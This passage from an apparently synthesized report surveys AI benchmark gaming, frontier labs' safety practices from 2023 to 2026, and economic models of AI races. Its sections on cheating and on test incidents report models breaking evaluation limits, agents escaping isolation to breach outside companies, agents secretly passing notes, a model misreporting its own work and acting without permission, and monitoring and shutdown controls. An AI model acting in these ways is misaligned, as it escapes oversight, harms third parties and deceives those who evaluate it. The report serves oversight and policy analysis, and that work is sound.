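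Several Cohere researchers co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and Cohere had its own models in the ranking. LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures, but the gap between second and 32nd place doesn't depend on those figures.

### A lab that paid for the questions

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard maths problems with unpublished answers. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, when no other model had passed 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was holding some problems back as a check.

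The public release of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The released model differed from the December one, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the score isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. But a lab that can read the questions knows which skills to work on, even if it never trains on them, and rival labs didn't have that advantage.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

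ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple computer games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a model gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves at each step. It is not told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by playing.

The score depends on the number of moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. A model gets 100 per cent if it completes every level in that many moves or fewer. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

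At the benchmark's launch, the best official score by a frontier model was 0.51 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later attributed its model's poor results to two features of ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software a model needs to show it the game, carry out its moves and control how much of the past it can see.

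- It threw away the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh every time.
- Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to a sixth.

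According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use the same setup for every lab to keep the comparison fair. The official score did understate what customers would get, because they normally use OpenAI's models with these settings on. But the new figure came from the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, so it wasn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent on hidden games. If the settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in the same proportion, it would have reached about 22 per cent, still below Opus 5's.

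In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000. Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with the adapter at every reasoning-effort setting, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, so memory seems to have been the main obstacle. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, much as SPEC publishes base and peak results.

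The labs rank differently on the two scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of these figures for the autumn's models. ARC Prize lists the 97.7 per cent score without naming the setup, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one.

| Model | With an adapted setup | With the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
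| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI leads by 2 points in the first column and trails Anthropic by 11 in the second. The first column is more relevant to a buyer who plans to use each lab's own software, but its scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models.

Other people's software had raised scores even earlier. Zeng and colleagues reported 99 per cent on the public games with two older Claude models. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. They hadn't had the result verified, and they reran the lower-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Opus 5, but the team was promoting its own software. If these results are roughly right, models already had much of the necessary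 ability in the summer, and part of the rise from 30 to 100 per cent came from using that ability better.

Still, GPT-6.2's 100 per cent is a much more legitimate result than Nvidia's in 3DMark03, because Nvidia's tricks worked only along a fixed camera path, while keeping a model's reasoning helps on almost any long task. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called that model a step change, but said it was not claiming human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

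### Models that cheat

A lab can follow every rule and still get an inflated score if its model breaks them. In AISI's hacking tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network while staying within set limits. AISI says a model is cheating when it goes outside those limits to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for the answer. AISI does not use the word to imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

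In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models in its analysis had tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives each model's rate over 475 runs.

| Model | Lab | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

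The differences between OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is about three times its standard error, if the runs are independent. AISI found no clear link between the rates and capability, and thinks how a lab trains its models matters more. The true rates may be higher, since AISI searched the records with another AI model, which probably missed some cases.

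These are attempts to cheat, not successes. AISI staff also read the records by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the institute's published results. Reading by hand takes time, which a tester working to a launch date may not have. Testers can't rely on asking the model instead, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of CAISI in the United States, addresses the same problem.

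### Problems without an answer key

Leaked answers can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Labs publicise successes like these more than failures, so these results are better evidence of what models can do at their best than of which lab is ahead.

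Other evidence is less spectacular. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. In ARC Prize's competition, where programs run offline on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing by AISI, which sells no models, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

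Reports from users are more mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. He reports that most feedback on it was negative. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". This is one commentator's reading of one model, but it is what we would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom if understanding a user's wishes is harder to score than solving puzzles.

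As with computer chips, the progress is large compared with the known distortions, but the differences between rivals are small. The best verified commercial score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 58 points in less than a year, while the top three labs are within 2 points of one another. An 8-point error, the size of the drop that Zhang and colleagues found in arithmetic, would leave most of the 58-point gain intact but could put any of the three labs first.

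### Who runs the AI benchmarks

AI has no equivalent of SPEC, which has one rulebook and a committee of competitors. A mix of charities, companies and government bodies referees AI benchmarks.

| Referee | Where the money comes from | What it can do about a misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Donors | Refuse to verify it, or publish a second score beside it |
| LMArena | Investors, and AI companies that buy its evaluations | Relabel, retest or remove a model |
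| Epoch AI | Grants and commissions, including OpenAI's for FrontierMath | Run the test itself, with problems it has held back |
| AISI and CAISI | The British and American governments | Publish what they find |

Some companies that build products on the labs' models, such as Cognition (which makes Devin) and Harvey (which sells AI to law firms), also write tests. Like the insurers who pay for crash tests, these companies lose money if a model is bad, but they also depend on the labs as suppliers.

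These sanctions are weaker than SPEC's, because a lab can often download an AI benchmark, run it in its own way and announce the result. But a referee can quickly publish a better number. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize released the 62.7 per cent figure on the day GPT-6 Astra launched. Reporters therefore had it while the launch was still news.

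Outside testers also need the labs' cooperation. The leading models run on the labs' computers, so ARC Prize has to send hidden puzzles there to test them. It calls this set of puzzles "semi-private" for that reason. AISI didn't have full access to GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it couldn't analyse the reasoning behind their cheating.

An organisation that runs a benchmark can still replace an outdated test without anyone's permission, as SPEC does, but it now has to do so much more often. SPEC's last processor suite was in use for nine years, whereas AI models went from under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

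## Has rivalry led AI labs to do less safety work? Evidence from 2023–2026

AI labs publish their benchmark scores but not their safety budgets, so it is much easier to tell which lab leads than which has cut its safety work. The evidence is mostly news reports, the labs' published promises, their decisions to delay or withhold models, and their own accounts of what went wrong.

A lab could cut safety work by testing for less time, publishing later or less detailed safety reports, weakening its promises or using fewer safeguards. Each of these changes can also have a harmless explanation. For example, a lab may spend less time testing because it has automated its tests. To attribute a cut to rivalry, we also need evidence linking it to a competitor, such as a launch date chosen to beat one or a manager who gives competition as the reason. Hill and Stein could compare scientists who were racing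 with others who had little reason to, but every frontier lab is racing, so we have no similar comparison group.

### Shorter tests and late safety reports

The most specific reports concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that the team testing for catastrophic risks had compressed its work into about a week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results.

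Both newspapers relied largely on people they didn't name. But Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team researching how to control very capable AI, wrote publicly on resigning in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine reported the same month, again from unnamed sources, that the team never received the 20 per cent of OpenAI's existing computing power that the company had promised it in 2023.

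In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for tests that had once taken months. One GPT-4 tester recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation probably explains some of the difference, but outside specialists still need time to think of new ways a model could be misused.

Late or missing safety reports are easier to verify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and risks, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Either lab may have done the tests but not written them up by release, and no evidence links either decision to a particular rival.

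Reports of cuts continued in 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, the same people could be doing the same work in other departments.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The three leading labs each publish a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. OpenAI last rewrote its framework in April 2025 and still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July. In all three, the lab allows for the possibility that its rivals will be less careful.

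| Lab | Situation | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another frontier lab "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Google | Other public models are as capable and have few safeguards | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |
| Anthropic | The safety measures it recommends for the whole industry | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

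OpenAI can use its clause only if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 5 and a rival releases a model with safeguards of 2. OpenAI could then go down to 3, but not to 2. Two labs with this clause couldn't push each other's safeguards all the way down, but a careless third lab could lead both to lower theirs. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation.

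Google's reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyber-attack needs only one model without safeguards, so a second one adds little danger. The reasoning fails for accidents, because each careless lab can cause its own. If three labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is 27 per cent. Google seems to recognise this difference, since it lists rivals' weak safeguards as a consideration for misuse but not for models that might automate AI research. But for protection against theft, it may treat matching the security of similar models as adequate in every category, so its model could be judged secure enough even if all the labs had the same weakness.

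The April version of Google's framework is stricter than the previous one in other respects. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now starts assessing some risks at a lower level of capability and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if one lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

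Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The link to rivalry is therefore explicit in this case, though it is uncertain in most of the others.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

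- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained those risks, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

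Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous situation according to Armstrong's model. The leading labs are only weeks apart on benchmarks, so Anthropic would also find it hard to show that it had a significant lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, arguing that three months left too little time for thorough tests. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between the models it had tested and the level of capability that would require stronger safeguards, because it considered the science of testing too immature to justify a precise figure. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude some insider threats,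 eight days before releasing the first model held to that standard. The timing could reflect competitive pressure, but Anthropic gave technical reasons for all these changes and didn't mention competitors.

A lab can weaken a promise without doing less safety work. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, emphasises in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also began publishing overall assessments of the risks from its models, which it must share in full with at least 200 employees. But the old promise mattered most for the future, when keeping it might have been expensive. It also gave other labs a reason to expect Anthropic to be careful, which made it less risky for them to be careful too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and asked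 why any other lab should make them.

### Models that OpenAI delayed or dropped

OpenAI has also held models back. In the summer of 2025 it twice postponed a model it planned to let anyone download. Samaa TV reports that Sam Altman wanted more safety tests because the company couldn't withdraw the model once it was released. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped its own staff from using a new model for long tasks after incidents that led it to rebuild its safeguards.

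The delays that year grew longer and more expensive. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards. It also extended its monitoring, which uses detectors and other AI models to look for signs of trouble in a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

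OpenAI made this announcement just after Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the simplest race models, a lab should keep going if its closest rival does. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, which may have changed its view of the risk or of its reputation, and both companies were preparing to go public.

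OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large training run restarted on 28 August. Six days later OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and kept its most advanced hacking abilities for a smaller group of testers. This was just under four weeks after the warning of 7 August, about the 20 business days that the European Commission's code suggests for most tests of systemic risks. In OpenAI's tests, the new model refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI expected the extra safeguards to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work too.

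OpenAI then abandoned its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the reasons, from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks alone. But it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

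This is the best evidence that a lab in a close race can put safety first. A named executive explained the decision, and OpenAI gave up a more capable product. But two circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI was already selling a leading model, less than a month old, which then held the record on ARC-AGI-3. Customers would also soon notice a model that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so a lab has a commercial reason to fix those faults. We don't know whether OpenAI would have withheld a model whose only fault was that it endangered people other than its customers.

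### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several labs discovered that models they were testing had broken into real computer systems. During a hacking test at OpenAI, agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, had been passing notes to one another for months, and had also breached a second company. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests. Meta reported similar behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

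These incidents show that the labs' safety margins were too small, but not that the labs had reduced them or that rivalry was the reason.

The models' own behaviour explains much of the incident. OpenAI later built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A better-behaved model might therefore not have caused the incident.

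The labs also made mistakes. OpenAI's models used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every model that was using tools. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation, but it had set up the test wrongly and left them connected to the internet. It still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

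The labs do not cite haste as a cause in any of their documents. The British government's testers at AISI, a partial comparison group, also had trouble. They recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during their own hacking tests, including attempts to create false identities online. This suggests that models can evade testers who have no product to sell, though government testers may also be working to a launch date.

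Still, OpenAI wrote that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted the cost and delays only after the accident. Competition may have made it reluctant to do so sooner, or it may have underestimated its models.

A smaller incident followed in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how an agent in training found a limited way to reach the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the activity continued for about another two and a half hours. Monitoring worked much better than in July, but the barriers failed again. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers. It has since built a central control that can stop a model within 35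 seconds of an order.

### Safeguards on models inside the labs

Most safety promises concern models that customers use, but labs use new models themselves first. At a briefing reported by Gioino on 2 October 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, warned that models inside the labs often run without the safeguards on public versions and may not have had much safety testing. Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the incidents, but did not name one. He also thought the tests labs publish may not represent how they use their models.

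Both leading labs have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic said its models had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

Labs have a good reason to remove some safeguards during a test, because a model that refuses to hack will look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models had reduced safeguards to allow full testing of their hacking abilities. This reason for removing safeguards doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do. But competition might discourage monitoring, because it uses computing power that could go to training, and customers would have no way of noticing its absence.

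OpenAI has since changed its practice. It says that staff could use GPT-6 Astra only after the model had passed an alignment evaluation, and that the company monitored everything the model did. The gap Chan warned about was real, but at least one lab had begun to close it by the time of the briefing.

### What the record supports

The labs' own documents show that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, citing competition as one reason, and that OpenAI and Google make some of their requirements depend on other labs' models. They also show that both OpenAI and Anthropic ran powerful models without important safeguards. The claim that a lab shortened its tests to beat a rival rests mostly on anonymous sources. Several newspapers gave broadly consistent accounts, which makes the claim about GPT-4o fairly believable, but outsiders can't check how much the missing time mattered.

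The delays of 2026 are also well documented, though largely by OpenAI, which benefits from looking careful. They make it hard to argue that competition always overrides caution. But most of them came after the July break-in, so they may show how a lab behaves after such an incident more than how it normally behaves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

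Labs don't publish the figures needed to tell whether rivalry has reduced safety work overall. Suppose a lab's safety spending rose from 10 to 20 between 2024 and 2026 while its total spending rose from 100 to 400. Its safety spending would have doubled in amount but halved as a share of its budget, while its models became able to do far more damage. Neither figure would show what the lab would have spent without competitors. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how much safety staff, computing power and testing time each lab gave every model, over enough launches to see whether these fall when a rival is about to release.

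## Which market structures are safer? Models and experiments of 2026

In 2026, several economists modeled competition between AI labs, varying conditions such as the number of leading labs and the reward for coming first. Other researchers had people, and then language models, play a simplified AI race. The results conflict in places, mostly because the studies differ on a few assumptions, such as whether an extra lab brings extra danger.

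### Spreading the same resources over more labs

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety, so spending more on safety makes a disaster less likely but also makes the firm less likely to build AGI first.

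When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, reported by the policy school where two of the researchers work (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

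Suppose there are two firms. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, each firm loses 100 in a disaster, and AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing one. The firm that builds AGI can expect 40 − 60 = −20, so both firms would be better off if nobody built it. But if one firm goes ahead, the other expects −60 if it stays out and −40 if it joins the race, because joining gives it an even chance of building AGI first. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to.

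A worse disaster wouldn't change that choice. If the loss were 1,000, the second firm would expect −600 by staying out and −580 by joining, so joining would still be better by 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument about the timing of deployment. The risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out, so its size doesn't deter any of them. This holds only if a firm can't make the disaster less likely by holding back.

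In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more computing power makes a disaster less likely once AGI arrives, because firms have enough for both speed and safety. Above that number, it makes a disaster more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government would first need to know whether its market is above or below the critical number, which depends on how the labs value winning and disaster, and that is hard to measure.

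### What a month of delay costs a racing lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) worked out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a racing lab will accept the delay.

In the model, N equally placed labs race. A disaster at any of them destroys them all. Without a disaster, every lab gets a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much being early matters. The monthly discount rate is r.

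Let V be the amount by which the industry's total hazard falls if every lab takes a month longer. A lab that delays alone compares the following.

- It saves only V/N, because its own work creates one Nth of the hazard.
- It loses r, because all its rewards come a month later.
- It also becomes less likely to win the prize. A lab level with its rivals wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by Π and dividing by what the lab expects to own, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

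The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule delays all the labs together. This saves all of V without changing any lab's chance of winning the prize, so the delay is worthwhile for the labs jointly if V ≥ r.

Gan's main example has three labs, with r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if V is at least 8.3 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent under a common rule. Of the 8.3 per cent, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard that each lab ignores, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize.

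### Two, three and four labs

To turn this condition into probabilities, Gan used a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three labs at full speed take 18 months to get from the first to the second and have a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Gan assumed that these labs spend half their computing power making AI more capable, and chose κ so that racing labs would pick that share.

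| | Hazard a month's delay must save | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption, and the other probabilities depend on it, so none of them is a forecast. When Gan instead assumed a 25 per cent chance of disaster for three racing labs, a common rule lowered it to 3.8 per cent. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no positive κ produces the assumed race, because labs impatient for profits would exceed its speed even without a prize.

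The benefit of delay also depends on safety researchers using the time to learn. In the model they do, so people understand each new level of capability better when it arrives. If researchers learned nothing, a slower race would just mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

Gan also held safety work at 5 per cent of computing power. When safety improves for some other reason, racing labs speed up. For example, if safety research were 25 per cent more productive, the chance of disaster at the old speed would fall from 75 to 63 per cent, but the labs would go faster and raise it to 66. Forcing every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety lowers the risk to 54 per cent, still far above the 6 per cent under a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026,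 which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

The labs in this model earn nothing from customers during the race, so they can't lose customers by being careless. Like Loury's patent race, the model therefore can't test whether customers make labs safer.

### The prize and the harm to rivals

In Gan's model, a lab hurries because being early helps it win a prize and because it ignores most of the hazard it creates for other labs. Removing the first reason lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 12 per cent. Removing only the second, so that each lab counts all the hazard from its own research, lowers the chance to 33 per cent.

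The two reasons reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also more willing to gamble for the prize. The share of the difference between racing and a common rule that Gan attributes to the prize therefore depends on which reason is counted first. It is 91 per cent if the prize is counted first, 39 per cent if it is counted second and 65 per cent on average. In the lower-risk case the average is 44 per cent, so the ignored hazard is slightly more important.

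A smaller prize also lowers the chance of disaster. In the main example, the prize is three times as large as the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the two were equal, the chance of disaster would be 49 per cent instead of 75. It would also be 49 per cent if the prize stayed the same but a head start mattered half as much. This is encouraging for a market where customers switch easily and a lab can make money in second place.

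### When one lab holds back

If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule by itself, its rivals cut the share of their computing that goes to research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. Most of the fall comes from the careful lab's own work becoming safer, since the chance would still drop to about 61 per cent if the other two did not slow at all.

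Milder restraint is proportionally about as effective. If one lab limits research to 10 per cent of its computing, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all the labs do.

Whether rivals slow down when one lab does depends on the market. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a lab that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. But Gan found that when one of N labs holds back a little, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the business each lab keeps, and speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize must be more than three times that business, and with four labs more than eight times.

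The common pace isn't stable without enforcement either. Each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept to it, which is one reason a lab might sincerely ask for regulation and still race in the meantime. Bueno de Mesquita draws the same conclusion about AI companies' calls for industry-wide rules.

### Does an extra lab bring its own danger?

Gan assumes in the results for two, three and four labs that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Under this assumption, each new lab leaves the others responsible for a smaller share of the hazard, so they are less inclined to take it into account.

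Gan also considered labs that each bring their own danger, equal to a third of the original total. The condition for accepting a month's delay becomes

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB).

With the earlier numbers, the right-hand side is 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. After the third lab, newcomers make the others slightly more willing to wait, because each lab has a smaller chance of the prize but would still lose its whole business in a disaster. Labs can therefore spend a smaller share of their computing on capability research as the market grows. But the total risk rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs can cause a disaster.

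This helps explain why Polborn found in his 2025 model that two labs are the most dangerous number, while his joint 2026 paper finds that more firms are worse. In the 2025 model, a lab that slightly loosens its restrictions raises its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of labs. This factor is 0.25 for two labs, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four, while the added risk of disaster stays the same.

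In that model, extra labs also add no danger of their own, because only the least restricted technology can cross the unknown limit. All the labs end up with equally loose restrictions, determined only by the lab that most wants to win. Assuming that extra labs add no danger seems reasonable if the danger comes from the technology itself, so that every lab would meet it at the same point. For accidents that depend on one lab's mistakes, such as a badly isolated test, it is more realistic to assume that each lab adds its own risk.

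### If labs published everything at once

Gan considered an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes each discovery about capability, so all the labs work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together.

This removes both reasons to hurry. No lab can get ahead, so extra research doesn't help it win the prize. Extra research also moves every lab forward by the same amount and raises the hazard in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to do more research therefore faces the same tradeoff between danger and delay as the whole industry, and the condition for waiting a month returns to V ≥ r. With the main example's numbers, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement.

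Letting inspectors see how much computing a lab uses for safety may reassure its rivals. Unlike publishing findings, it doesn't give them the lab's discoveries, so the lab can still get ahead.

Real open releases also differ from the ones Gan models. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, which by Gan's numbers multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.25. A lab may also release a finished model but keep the research behind it private, so it again has a reason to rush that research. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who can read what domestic labs publish.

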